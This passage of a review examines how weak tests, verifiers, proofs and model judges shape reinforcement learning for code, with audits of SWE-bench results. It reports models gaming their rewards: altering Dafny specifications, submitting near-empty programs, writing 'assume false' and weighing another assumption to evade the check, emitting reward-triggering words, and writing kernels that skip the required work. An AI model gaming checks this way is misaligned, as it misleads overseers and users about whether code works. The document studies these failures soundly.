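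Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives against written rules and classed 1,342 (47.57%) as truly wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36% to 61%, because the errors cluster in a few tasks. Earlier versions of the rules gave 68.84% and then 59.91%. New rules could only reduce the number of programs classed as wrong, so another round might lower the figure again. The shares for the other two models were 45.37% and 62.78%, but the second came from a less thorough audit.

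Combining the counts shows that about 7% of the rewarded attempts in the weak-test arm were wrong. That is far less than 45.9%, but the errors were concentrated. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so GRPO could reinforce only wrong code. On tasks where every passing program in the initial sample had been a false positive, only 14.9% of the groups with mixed rewards contained a program that also passed the extra tests, compared with 98.8% on the clean tasks.

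### Did training teach new errors?

Zhang concludes that RLVR selected errors the models already made and taught them no new ones. If the models had learned to exploit the weak tests, false positives should have made up a growing share of the rewarded attempts. For Qwen, the share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, too small a rise to distinguish from chance. The share was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek-Coder. The false positives also looked like honest attempts. In the task that produced them most persistently, all 55 programs that the audit classed as wrong were different, and a search for signs of deliberate cheating found none.

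These results fit the prediction that equal rewards give a correct program no advantage over a wrong one. But without a KL penalty, the more common of two accepted programs should slowly become even more common, and the results show no such drift. The average might hide it, because the drift would favor the correct program on tasks where it is already more common and the wrong program on the others.

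The most direct evidence comes from the models before training. Zhang picked 11 tasks with a recurring wrong output and sampled new programs from the three base models. On 9 of the 11 tasks, that output made up at least as large a share of the base models' false positives as of the trained models'. On one of these, it appeared in 63.7% of the false positives before training and 61.0% after.

This control is less decisive than it sounds. The 9 is an average over the three model families. Pooling their programs gives 7 of 11, and leaving out very small samples gives 10. According to the audit, the failures on five of the 11 tasks are mostly due to the extra tests, the wording of the task or slow code, so the "wrong" outputs there are often not wrong. On five of the other six tasks, the base models matched the trained ones. The comparison also includes only programs that had passed the weak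 tests. It shows that the same kinds of mistake existed before training, but not how often a user would have met them.

The runs were also very short. The paper's counts imply 6,400 attempts per run, with eight attempts each time a task came up, so each task came up only about three times, compared with the hundreds or thousands of passes that Lambert describes. Zhang extended the test to 800 steps for DeepSeek-Coder and Llama, with three seeds each, and again found no growth in false positives, but each task still came up only about six times. For Llama, the test also had a less than 50% chance of detecting a rise of four percentage points.

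The weak tests may have done some damage where one would expect it, on tasks whose original tests were leaky. On 47 such held-out tasks, the Qwen model trained on strong tests scored 1.60 points higher than the one trained on weak tests, while on the 81 clean MBPP tasks there was practically no difference. But five tasks account for 60% of that gap, Zhang chose this comparison after seeing the data, and the difference was reversed for DeepSeek-Coder, so the result is at best a reason to run a larger experiment.

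Larger models are the other open question, since their mistakes may be harder to notice. In a follow-up, Zhang had DeepSeek-V4-Pro read programs without running them and estimate whether each was correct. When a small model had written the programs, DeepSeek rated a correct one above a false positive about 89% of the time. For programs DeepSeek had written itself, the figure was 62%, where guessing gives 50%. Another large model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, scored 59% on DeepSeek's programs, so DeepSeek's low score was probably not due to bias towards its own work. The two sets of programs differ in more than which model wrote them, and Zhang does not claim that the result holds for other large models.

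The study is a preprint by a single author, Zhang. The paper discloses that language models wrote and ran the code, helped design the study and drafted the text, while Zhang approved the plans in advance and made the final rulings in the audit. The small average gap and the match between leaky tasks and false positives came from planned tests, so they deserve more trust than the claim that training taught no new errors, which rests on exploratory analysis of small models in short runs.

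### Random mistakes and blind spots

The errors of a fixed test suite behave differently from random errors, which most earlier work on noisy rewards studied. That work might lead one to expect only a small loss from a faulty verifier, but this may not apply to test suites.

Suppose a model can write one wrong program and one correct program for each of five tasks. The first verifier reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, so on every task the wrong program earns an average reward of 0.2 and the correct one 0.8. Any single verdict may be wrong, but the more often training repeats a task, the more clearly the average rewards favour the correct program.

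A verifier that is perfect on four of the five tasks but always accepts the wrong program on the fifth also accepts wrong programs 20% of the time, averaged over the tasks. On the fifth task, the correct and wrong programs both earn a reward of 1 every time, so more training on that task adds no information about which is correct. The model can learn to prefer the correct program only if something it learns from the other four tasks carries over.

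Plesner and colleagues found little loss from random errors at 20% noise. At 30%, the average score was still only about two points below training without noise, but at 40% it fell substantially. With 40% noise, the chance of passing all the tests in one attempt was 75.6%, compared with 81.4% without noise, but the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts was unchanged. So random noise may make a model less reliable on problems it can still solve.

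They also compared reversing the test results of whole groups of programs with reversing those of individual programs within a group. When 10% of all groups were reversed, the best score was 0.891, close to the 0.900 without noise. When individual programs were reversed, it fell to 0.864. Reversing a whole group sometimes points the update in the wrong direction but keeps the information about which programs did better than others, while reversing one program's results mixes up that information. The individual-program experiments had only two runs, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

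Plesner and colleagues then replaced the tests with language models that read the code and predicted which tests it would pass. Such judges can repeat the same mistake on similar programs. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The smaller judge may have made more mistakes overall, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of repeating the same mistake.

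Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract long decimal numbers. Because the answers are easy to check exactly, the researchers could introduce a chosen error into the verifier and still measure true accuracy. With a perfect verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

Random errors slowed training but barely changed the final performance. The same was true when the verifier consistently rejected certain correct answers. In one extreme case, it rejected every answer written in English. The Qwen model switched to Chinese and kept improving. OLMo filled its responses with repetitive English words, which caused errors in the language detector.

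Consistently accepting wrong answers did more damage. In one setting, the verifier accepted any answer that was close enough to the right one. Within about 50 steps it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, because the model had learned to get close. Since nearly every attempt was rewarded, the model had little left to learn from, and its accuracy leveled off well below what it reached with a perfect verifier.

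In another setting, any response that contained a particular word earned the reward. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with "Certainly!" and mostly went on to calculate properly, so accuracy levelled off. When the word was "python", the model wrote something that looked like Python code and then made up the output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measure how well a habit goes together with right answers. Let A*(y) be the advantage that response y would get from a perfect verifier, and let S be the set of responses that contain the rewarded pattern. The measure is

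```
C  =  average of A*(y) over all responses y in S
```

If C is positive, responses with the pattern tend to be better than average, and rewarding the pattern usually makes progress level off. If C is negative, rewarding the pattern can destroy the skill when the pattern is already common, but a rare pattern tends to die out before it does any harm. By this measure, rewarding code that leaves out checks for empty input would be dangerous if most tasks needed such a check, and only mildly harmful if few did.

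The verifier's overall error rate didn't predict the outcome. Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. It then accepted fewer wrong answers than before, but the results were worse, particularly for OLMo, apparently because the reward now pushed all the answers in one direction.

Zhang's models did not stall or collapse, probably because no single trick earned a reward on every task. In the arithmetic runs, starting an answer with "Certainly" earned a reward on every problem, so the model needed to learn only that. The gaps in MBPP's tests are specific to each task, and most of the tasks had no known gap. A wrong way to count uppercase letters, for example, earns nothing on a task about matching brackets. The arithmetic runs also involved 128,000 attempts each, twenty times as many as one of Zhang's 400-step runs.

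By that reasoning, the worst gap in a set of coding tasks would be one that many tasks share, such as having no tests with empty lists. MBPP's small tests may well share such gaps, but Zhang did not sort the errors by type of gap, and Egashira and colleagues did not study code.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) describes an anonymous study which found that making half of the training verifiers too permissive lowered a model's true ability by 7 points, many times the gap that Zhang measured. However, this result is second-hand, and the study weakened a larger share of its verifiers than the MBPP experiment, where 77 of 250 tasks were leaky.

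### Sampling until the tests pass

False positives also limit what people can get from a model without training it. People often sample programs from a coding model until one passes the tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this method in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using the tests of MBPP and HumanEval. According to Zhang's summary, they found that false positives limit accuracy no matter how much computation is used.

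The ceiling is easy to derive for a single task. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability c, is a false positive with probability f, and otherwise fails the tests. If the user stops at the first program that passes, the chance of having a correct program after at most k attempts is

```
[ c / (c + f) ]  ·  [ 1 − (1 − c − f)^k ]
```

The second factor approaches 1 as k grows, but the first doesn't change. For `average_rating`, the base model writes the correct program 10% of the time and the one that crashes on an empty list 60% of the time. With the three weak tests, the user gets a correct program 10% of the time after one attempt, 13% after two, and at most one time in seven, or about 14%, however many attempts the model makes.

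On hard tasks, extra attempts can leave the user worse off. Suppose a model writes a correct program once in a thousand attempts and a wrong program that passes the tests once in a hundred. After one attempt, the program will almost always have failed the tests, so the user knows there is no solution yet. After 500 attempts, there is a 99.6% chance that the user has a program that passes, but only a 9% chance that the user has one that is correct. In about 90% of cases, the user ends up with a wrong program that looks finished instead of a visible failure.

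RLVR with a KL penalty has the same limit of one in seven on this task, unless training on other tasks carries over. Resampling cannot exceed that limit because it draws from the same model every time, so the ratio of correct programs to false positives never improves.

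## Changing the reward

A different reward can improve the ratio of correct programs to false positives, as the extra test with an empty list did in the three-program example. The changes below are meant to stop rewarding wrong or inferior code, or to help a model learn when almost none of its programs pass. Each change has drawbacks, and the useful evidence that it works comes from comparisons on checks that were not used in training.

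### More tests and wider inputs

Zhang's comparison of the MBPP and MBPP+ tests found almost no difference on new tasks, but it used models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a comparison with a larger model in *TritonRL*. They trained Qwen3-8B to write GPU kernels, which are small programs that run a numerical operation on a graphics processor. Each task gives the operation in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and asks for a kernel in Triton, a language for writing kernels. The verifier runs both versions on five random inputs and compares the results.

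The model first learned to imitate either DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, and then trained with GRPO on tasks from a collection of about 11,000. In some runs, Woo and colleagues had GPT-OSS write extra input generators, so that a task could appear with up to five different array sizes. They then gave each trained model ten attempts at each of 100 single-operation tasks from KernelBench. The model that had imitated GPT-OSS solved 88% of the tasks when trained with the extra inputs and 76% when trained without them. The model that had imitated DeepSeek-R1 solved 78% in both cases.

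This is weak evidence that harder tests help. Only one of the two models improved, and each array size counted as a separate task, so a program did not necessarily have to pass more tests. The gain may come from more varied practice rather than from catching wrong kernels.

Generated tests also introduce errors. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) started from contest problems with about 25 generated tests each, and kept only problems whose tests accepted at least 90% of the known correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of the known wrong ones. A test suite that barely meets this standard accepts one in ten of the wrong submissions, probably the most convincing ones.

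Adversarial attacks could lead to better tests, because each wrong patch that Rajan's attacks got past SWE-bench reveals a behaviour that the suite doesn't check. But someone still has to decide what the program should do there, and reference solutions can be wrong, as the faulty expected answers in MBPP+ show.

### Kernels that skip the work

Testing on more inputs cannot catch every false positive. Woo and colleagues give an example of a program whose Triton kernel only copies data, while PyTorch's built-in matrix multiplication computes the result. The output is correct on every input, but the program is wrong because the task was to write the kernel.

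They therefore rewarded a program only if it passed two further checks. A rule-based check flags reliance on PyTorch's ready-made operations and looks for a Triton kernel that the program calls. A large language model, Qwen3-235B, then judges whether the kernel does what the task requires. The table gives the percentage of KernelBench tasks solved in ten attempts, with and without the check for substitutes. Level 1 tasks are single operations, and Level 2 tasks are short sequences that the kernel should combine.

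| Model | Level 1, unchecked | Level 1, checked | Level 2, unchecked | Level 2, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 23 | 56 | 0 |
| AutoTriton | 87 | 57 | 94 | 1 |
| Imitating DeepSeek-R1, before RLVR | 60 | 54 | 67 | 13 |
| The same model after RLVR | 81 | 78 | 77 | 23 |
| Imitating GPT-OSS, before RLVR | 73 | 64 | 25 | 13 |
| The same model after RLVR | 78 | 76 | 30 | 23 |

AutoTriton is another specialised model of the same size, trained with a reward for correct output. On Level 1, the check lowers its score by 30 points and that of the general-purpose Qwen3-8B by two. Woo and colleagues also found that AutoTriton's base model produced fewer such substitutes, so the specialised training probably made them more common.

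On Level 2, the habit appears even without RLVR. Qwen3-8B already loses all 56 points there. The model that imitated DeepSeek-R1 loses 54 points both before and after RLVR, although its checked score rises from 13% to 23%. Woo and colleagues ran this RLVR stage only on single-operation tasks, so the checks never removed the reward for substitutes on harder tasks. The choice of teacher mattered more, since the model that imitated GPT-OSS loses only 12 points before RLVR and 7 after.

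The comparison with AutoTriton does not isolate the effect of the checks, because Woo and colleagues also rewarded speed and scored the model's written plan separately from its code. The same kind of check supplied both the reward and the final score, so a kind of kernel that the judge regularly accepted by mistake would count as correct in both. The rise in checked scores during RLVR is good evidence that the model learned to write genuine kernels more often, but a test with a different judge, or with human readers, would be more convincing.

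### Credit for passing some of the tests

Stricter tests make it more likely that every program in a group fails, and GRPO learns nothing from such a group. A natural remedy is to reward a program for each test it passes, but this can also reward code that is almost right.

Suppose `average_rating` has its three original tests and one with an empty list. In the earlier group of eight, the five programs without the check earn 0.75 each, the correct one earns 1, the one that rounds down earns 0.5 and the one with the syntax error earns 0. The average is about 0.66, so the update makes the five faulty programs more likely. By the gradient formula for separate programs, they even become more likely relative to the correct one at first, because there are five of them. They become less likely only when the worse programs are rare and the average has passed 0.75. With an all-or-nothing reward, they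 would become less likely from the first step.

*Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested partial credit by training Qwen3-8B on 7,400 programming problems. The model had up to four attempts at each problem and received test results after each attempt. With an all-or-nothing reward, 60% to 70% of the groups typically gave no signal. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on five benchmarks.

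| Reward | HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench | CodeElo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tests or nothing | 91.2 | 60.9 | 43.3 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Share of tests passed | 91.7 | 59.5 | 43.5 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| Weighted share | 92.3 | 62.1 | 45.2 | 31.1 | 37.6 |
| Weighted share, plus a reward for passing all | 93.1 | 62.5 | 45.7 | 33.1 | 40.4 |

Simple partial credit did worse than the all-or-nothing reward on three of the five. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the number of easy tests. For 53% of the training problems, Qwen3-8B's programs already passed more than nine-tenths of the tests over 80% of the time, so small gains on easy tests could outweigh progress on the few hard ones. Their weighted version gives less weight to tests when many others are similarly difficult, and more to tests the model rarely passes.

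The weighting helped most on CodeElo's contest problems. On HumanEval+, the full method beat the all-or-nothing reward by about three of the 164 problems. The method can give more weight to an empty-list test that the model seldom passes, but only if the suite includes one.

### Paying for speed

Tests can also accept a program that is too slow to use, such as Lambert's Fibonacci function. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, trained Qwen3-32B to rewrite programs to run faster. The 1,413 training tasks covered six languages, and each task included a slow starting program and a faster one by an expert.

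A program that fails earns between −0.05 and 0.10, depending on how far it gets: code the harness cannot extract earns least, and code that runs but gives a wrong answer earns most. A program that passes the tests earns at least 0.15. Above that, the reward depends mainly on how much of the gap between the starting program and the expert's it closes:

```
share of gap closed  =  ( starting time − new time ) / ( starting time − expert's time )
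```

If the starting program takes 10 seconds, the expert's takes 2 and the model's takes 4, the model has closed 75% of the gap. It earns 0.75, plus a bonus of 0.16 for beating the starting program. Matching the expert would earn another 0.10.

Jing and colleagues trained other copies of the same model on the same tasks with different rewards. The table shows how many of 306 new tasks each copy solved.

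| Reward | Passes the tests | Also faster than the starting program | Also as fast as the expert's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 34 | 25 | 17 |
| Correctness only | 153 | 97 | 50 |
| Speed only | 116 | 97 | 54 |
| RLPF | 167 | 142 | 79 |

The comparison is well controlled, and the effect on speed is large. After correctness-only training, 37% of the correct programs were no faster than the starting program, compared with 15% after RLPF. The difference in correctness is less certain. The RLPF model solved 34 tasks that the correctness-only model failed, but failed 20 that the correctness-only model solved, and chance alone could produce that split.

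This run used 597 GPU-hours, modestly more than the 553 for the correctness-only run. Supplying an expert implementation for every task is a larger burden, though using GPT-5.4's working programs as the target instead gave results nearly as good. On a separate benchmark with no shared tasks, correctness changed little and programs ran 3.9% faster on average than the base model's, but that gain could be due to chance.

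RLPF takes reward away from slow programs but not from wrong programs that pass the tests. It could even favour some of these wrong programs, because leaving out a check saves time. For `average_rating` the saving is too small to measure, but a parser that never checks for overflow might run noticeably faster. Jing and colleagues report that the tests still caught errors after training, including boundary cases in parsing and integer overflow. Testing the trained models' programs on additional unusual inputs would show whether rewarding speed had made such errors more common.

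Ordinary tests also tend to miss security and maintainability. Rewarding them would require a measurement as direct as running time, since a model could satisfy an automatic scanner or a style rule without making its code safer or easier to change.

### What a proof checks

A test suite checks the inputs that someone chose, while a program verifier such as Dafny tries to prove that a program meets a written specification on every input. (Dafny is both a programming language and the tool that checks programs in it.) The following method, adapted from an example by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, looks for the first position of a number in an array:

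```dafny
method FirstPosition(items: array<int>, target: int)
  returns (n: int)
  // specification
  ensures 0 <= n <= items.Length
  ensures n < items.Length ==> items[n] == target
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < n ==> items[j] != target
{
  // code
  n := 0;
  while n < items.Length
    // annotations
    invariant 0 <= n <= items.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < n ==> items[j] != target
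  {
    if items[n] == target { return; }
    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

Under the specification, the result lies between zero and the array's length, any result below the length is a position that holds the target, and no position before the result holds the target. A result equal to the length therefore means that the target is absent.

The code is an ordinary loop. Its annotations state that, on every pass, `n` is within range and the target has not appeared so far. They don't change what the program does, but without them the verifier usually can't check a loop that may run any number of times.

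Dafny turns all of this into separate claims, called proof obligations. The claims are that the program never reads outside the array, that each annotation holds when the loop starts and after every pass, that the loop ends, and that the three promises hold wherever the method returns. An automatic logic solver tries to prove each claim, and Dafny lists those the solver cannot prove.

Some obligations apply even if they are not in the specification. Dafny requires every program to avoid dividing by zero, so it would reject a direct translation of `average_rating` even though nobody had thought of a product without ratings. A test suite would catch the error only if someone included that input.

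A proof-based reward also rejects correct code when the annotations are too weak. Rejecting correct answers mostly slowed training in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic runs, but it can be very common with proof-based rewards because models write programs much better than they write proofs.

### Training on proofs

Ma and colleagues trained several Qwen models with GRPO to write code and annotations for a given specification. The largest, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters. One set of tasks, 626 for training and 124 for testing, came from DafnyBench, a collection of mostly small programs. The model could run the verifier, read the errors and revise its program over up to 20 turns.

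The reward depends on the weighted share of obligations that a program satisfies, with a large bonus for a complete proof and penalties for cheating:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or lower |

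The penalties matter because a model can easily satisfy a verifier without solving the problem. Before training, the models altered the specification or broke a related rule in 10% to 45% of their submissions, depending on model size. In one logged attempt, the 35-billion-parameter model submitted an almost empty program, and Dafny reported success because there was nothing left to prove. The largest model's violations fell to near zero during training.

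| Training of the 35-billion-parameter model | Test programs with a complete proof |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference solutions | 53.2% |
| Reward only for a complete proof | 71.0% |
| Graded reward | 93.5% |

The last two runs used the same tasks, settings and number of steps. Partial credit worked much better here than rewarding the simple share of tests passed did for Wang and colleagues, probably in part because an incomplete proof can earn at most half the score of a complete one. The figure for each trained model comes from the checkpoint that did best on the test programs, so all three look somewhat better than they would on new programs. Models with 14 billion parameters or fewer gained 8 to 13 percentage points, and none got above about 53%.

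A second model, trained only to write annotations, also helped. Ma and colleagues analysed 1,589 test attempts, and in 165 of them the proof failed with the first model's annotations but succeeded with the second's. The second model almost never changed the code, so most of these programs were already correct and lacked only a proof.

The skill carried over to other verified programs. On a Dafny version of HumanEval, the trained model's success rate rose from 68% to 92%. On a Rust version, which used a verifier the model had not trained on, it rose from 17% to 37%. But both benchmarks test proving, and no run in the comparison used ordinary tests as the reward. The study shows that a graded proof reward beats a pass-or-fail one, but it does not show whether rewarding proofs leads a model to write better code than rewarding success on good tests does.

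Training this way takes a lot of compute and preparation. The main runs took about a week on 32 GPUs, and every task needs a specification before training starts. The typical specification is 16 lines long in DafnyBench and 117 lines long in SWE-Proof, which models real changes to Python projects.

### When the specification is wrong

A proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is right. If `FirstPosition` lacked the third promise, a program with the single line `n := items.Length;` would meet the other two. Its result is within range, and the second promise never applies because the result is never below the length. Dafny would therefore verify a search that reports every item as missing.

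A precondition, which limits the inputs a program must handle, can hide an error in another way. If the specification for `average_rating` requires at least one rating, the version without the check can be proved safe. Dafny would then make any verified caller prove that the list is not empty. But Dafny doesn't verify an ordinary web server, which would still pass in the empty list.

A contradictory specification is worse. One DafnyBench exercise asks for a whole number whose square lies strictly between x and y whenever y is more than 2 above x. No such number exists for x = 4 and y = 8, since 2² is 4 and 3² is 9. A second method calls the first with these values, and its own specification is that 1 equals 2. Dafny accepts the second method because it assumes the first method's specification holds, and any statement can be proved from an impossible guarantee.

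During an evaluation on this exercise, the model worked out that the number did not exist and wrote `assume false`, which tells Dafny to accept a contradiction. Dafny reported the whole program as proved, but the separate check for assumptions scored it −3. In its next response, the model considered whether a different assumption might pass the check. Ma and colleagues point out that the check relies on a list of forbidden constructs for each language, so its reliability depends on that list.

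They kept the specification fixed in all their experiments. Outside a benchmark, someone has to write the specification. If the same model writes both the specification and the code, it can make the proof easier by weakening the specification. Ma and colleagues cite studies that found such weakened specifications in models' output.

Even a sound specification may not describe the code that people will run. In a further experiment on SWE-Proof, the model had to fix a bug in a real Python project and prove correct a separate program that modelled the required behaviour. On the last evaluation, 87.2% of the proofs succeeded, but only 72.5% of the fixes passed the project's withheld tests. At least one task in seven therefore had a valid proof but a failed fix.

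The share of working fixes had risen from 59.6% during training, but the reward also included test results for the fixes on the training tasks, so the rise cannot be attributed to the proofs alone. In a run without the second model, the fixes did not clearly improve.

### Models as judges of code

When a task has neither good tests nor a specification, another model can read the program and estimate whether it is correct, but that model may also favour plausible code.

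Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained such judges with RLVR, starting from versions of Qwen2.5 that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. In each training example, the judge saw two to five programs for the same problem, exactly one of which passed all the tests, and earned a reward for picking it. The wrong programs in the 50,000 training examples passed at most half of the tests. In the table, "nearly right" means that the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of the tests. Guessing would pick the correct program about 32% of the time.

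| Size of judge | Wrong programs pass at most half the tests | Wrong programs nearly right | Misleading changes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 49.6% | 40.7% | 41.0% |
| 7 billion | 74.8% | 53.1% | 65.0% |
| 14 billion | 88.0% | 66.8% | 83.7% |

The largest judge does well when the wrong programs are obviously faulty, but picks one a third of the time when they are nearly right. A wrong program that passes every test in a weak suite may be even harder to spot.

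For the last column, Venkatkrishna and colleagues edited the programs to exploit known biases of language models as judges, making the wrong programs more appealing and the correct one less so. This lowered accuracy by 4 to 10 points. A judge with such a bias would reward a program for how it looks, and a model in training could learn to exploit that, as it could exploit a gap in a test suite.

The *Aletheia* figures measure judges on their own, whereas Wang and colleagues used one as a reward. Other researchers had trained this judge, AceCodeRM-7B, to score programs using pairs of better and worse solutions. When Qwen3-8B had one attempt per problem, training with these scores gave an average result about 0.9 points below training with all-or-nothing tests. When it had up to four attempts, training with the scores collapsed. A stronger judge might do better, but these results, from one judge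 in one set of experiments, give no reason to replace good tests where they exist.

### Requirements nobody stated

These rewards either compare a program with something that already exists, such as expected outputs, an expert's program or a specification, or rely on a judge who sees only the request. Suppose the request for `average_rating` doesn't mention products without ratings. Dafny would reject a program that could divide by zero, but it would accept one that returns 0 for an empty list if the specification covers only rated products. The shop would then show every new product as the worst in its catalogue.

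Adding a test for the empty list helps only if its author knows what the shop wants. A test that requires 0 would train the model to make this mistake, and one that requires `None` would be right only if the page can display "no ratings yet". A reward for calibrated confidence might train the model to state that it is unsure, but someone who knows the shop would still have to supply the answer.

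## Audits of code written by deployed models

The training comparisons so far mostly used open models, because the companies behind the leading models publish little about the rewards they use. For the models that most people use, the main evidence is the code those models write. Researchers collect code that passed its original tests, apply a stricter check and count the failures. Like the cipher tests, these audits cannot show whether an error came from pre-training or from the reward, because outsiders rarely have the version of the model from before RLVR.

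### Patches that pass but behave differently

Most audits of this kind use the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which accepts a patch if it passes the tests that came with the project's own fix. Three teams have re-examined accepted patches, and each defined failure differently.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) tested 877 accepted patches from three coding agents, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the official fix changed, so they first ran each project's complete test suite. They then used PatchDiff, a tool they built, in which GPT-4o mini writes tests to distinguish an agent's patch from the official fix. A test counted only if one patch passed it all 20 times and the other failed it at least once.

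*SWE-ABS* (March 2026) covers 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 agents on the benchmark's public leaderboard at the end of 2025. GPT-5 wrote extra tests for the code around each official fix. It also wrote convincing but wrong patches, then tests to catch them.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8. For each patch that passed, an auditing language model looked for a test that the official fix would pass and Claude's patch would fail.

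| Source of the patches | An accepted patch fails the audit if | Share that fails |
|---|---|---|
| CodeStory, LearnByInteract, OpenHands | it breaks another of the project's own tests | 7.8% |
| The same three agents | PatchDiff finds a difference from the official fix | 29.6% |
| Top 30 agents at the end of 2025 | it fails the extra tests in *SWE-ABS* | 19.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | the auditing model finds a difference from the official fix | 31.5% |

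Opus 4.8's patches passed the tests on 85.0% of the tasks and passed the audit on 58.2%. The gap of 26.8 points is a share of all tasks, and it equals 31.5% of the accepted patches (26.8 / 85.0). The paper mistakenly describes the 26.8 points as a share of the accepted patches.

A patch that behaves differently from the official fix may still be correct. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that two correct patches may handle an input differently if nobody has specified what should happen. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the patches that PatchDiff had flagged. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. Counting only the 22 as wrong, they estimate that 11% of all accepted patches were wrong. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%.

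*SWE-ABS* comes closer to counting real errors, because people checked the new tests. They found 53 tasks where a new test required a detail of the official fix that a correct patch didn't need, and they corrected those tests. Leaving out the 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, or 15.2% of the total. Nobody checked the differences found in Opus 4.8's patches by hand on that scale, so the 31.5% is better read as a rate of differences than of errors.

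The strength of the audit matters as much here as it did in Rajan's attacks on training suites, because a low failure rate can mean that the audit was weak. UTBoost, an earlier tool for adding tests, rejected only 105 of the 11,041 patches that *SWE-ABS* covers, about 1%. Wang and colleagues tried two existing test generators on 133 patches, and neither found any differences, while PatchDiff found differences in 56. The similar figures for Opus 4.8 and the three older agents do not show that models have stopped improving, because the auditors differed and the models passed different shares of the tasks. Opus 4.8 passed 85%, compared with 53% to 62% for the older agents, so its accepted patches cover more of the hard tasks.

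Many of the errors look familiar. In *SWE-ABS*, two people classified 100 of the rejected patches and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others. One Django task required changing how the program passes a database password to an outside command that accepts only text. The official fix converts the password to text first. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, although they would fail on a password stored as a number. One of the 25 came from the top-ranked agent, TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, whose overall score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% under the new tests.

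Other patches change too much or break other code. Of the 22 patches that Wang and colleagues judged wrong, 11 fixed the reported problem but broke another function. In one mode, SymPy, an algebra library, sometimes reported imaginary coordinates when there were none. CodeStory's patch skipped the check in that mode, so SymPy also accepted coordinates that were imaginary. The repair systems of 2015 made much the same mistake when they deleted the code that crashed. Among the 77 inspected patches, 21 differed from the official fix because they changed extra behaviour and only 4 because they left a change out. Some of the additions handled more situations than the official fix did and may have been improvements.

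Ma and colleagues also tested whether a more exact description of the task would help. With a formal specification for each issue, Opus 4.8 passed the tests on 94.0% to 96.2% of the tasks, depending on the verification language, compared with 85.0% without one. When told only which functions and files to change, it passed on 88.2%. So the model could often write an acceptable patch once it was told exactly what the code had to do. But the agent that prepared the specifications had seen the official fix and the hidden tests, so it may have supplied details that even a careful programmer could not have worked out from the issue.

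Opus 4.8 did no better when asked to write its own specification first, passing 83.8% to 85.6% of the tasks. When Ma and colleagues collected specifications without patches, a panel of language models judged that 42.5% of the specifications left out part of the behaviour the issue required.

### Tests that reject correct code

A failed test does not prove that code is wrong either. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported on 138 hard tasks, selected by OpenAI, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Those 82 make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, though some of the others may have faults too.

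In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its hidden tests load a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so any solution that gave the function another name failed before the tests checked its behaviour. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, one official update to SymPy fixed three bugs, and the tests checked all three, but the task described only one.

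A model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%. Opus 4.8 scored 85.0%, so it must have passed at least seven of the tasks that OpenAI considers faulty. A model might pass some of those through luck or by guessing the missing name. It may also have seen the solutions in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model wrote in its reasoning that a later version of Django had introduced it. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of some tasks.

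Pre-training can therefore supply correct code as well as plausible errors, and a benchmark built from public projects may reward a model for remembering the fix. Training tasks built the same way could have a related fault. If a test requires a name that appears only in the official fix, an equally good program that uses a different name earns no reward.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after leading models' scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249 in a separate review. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to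 24%.

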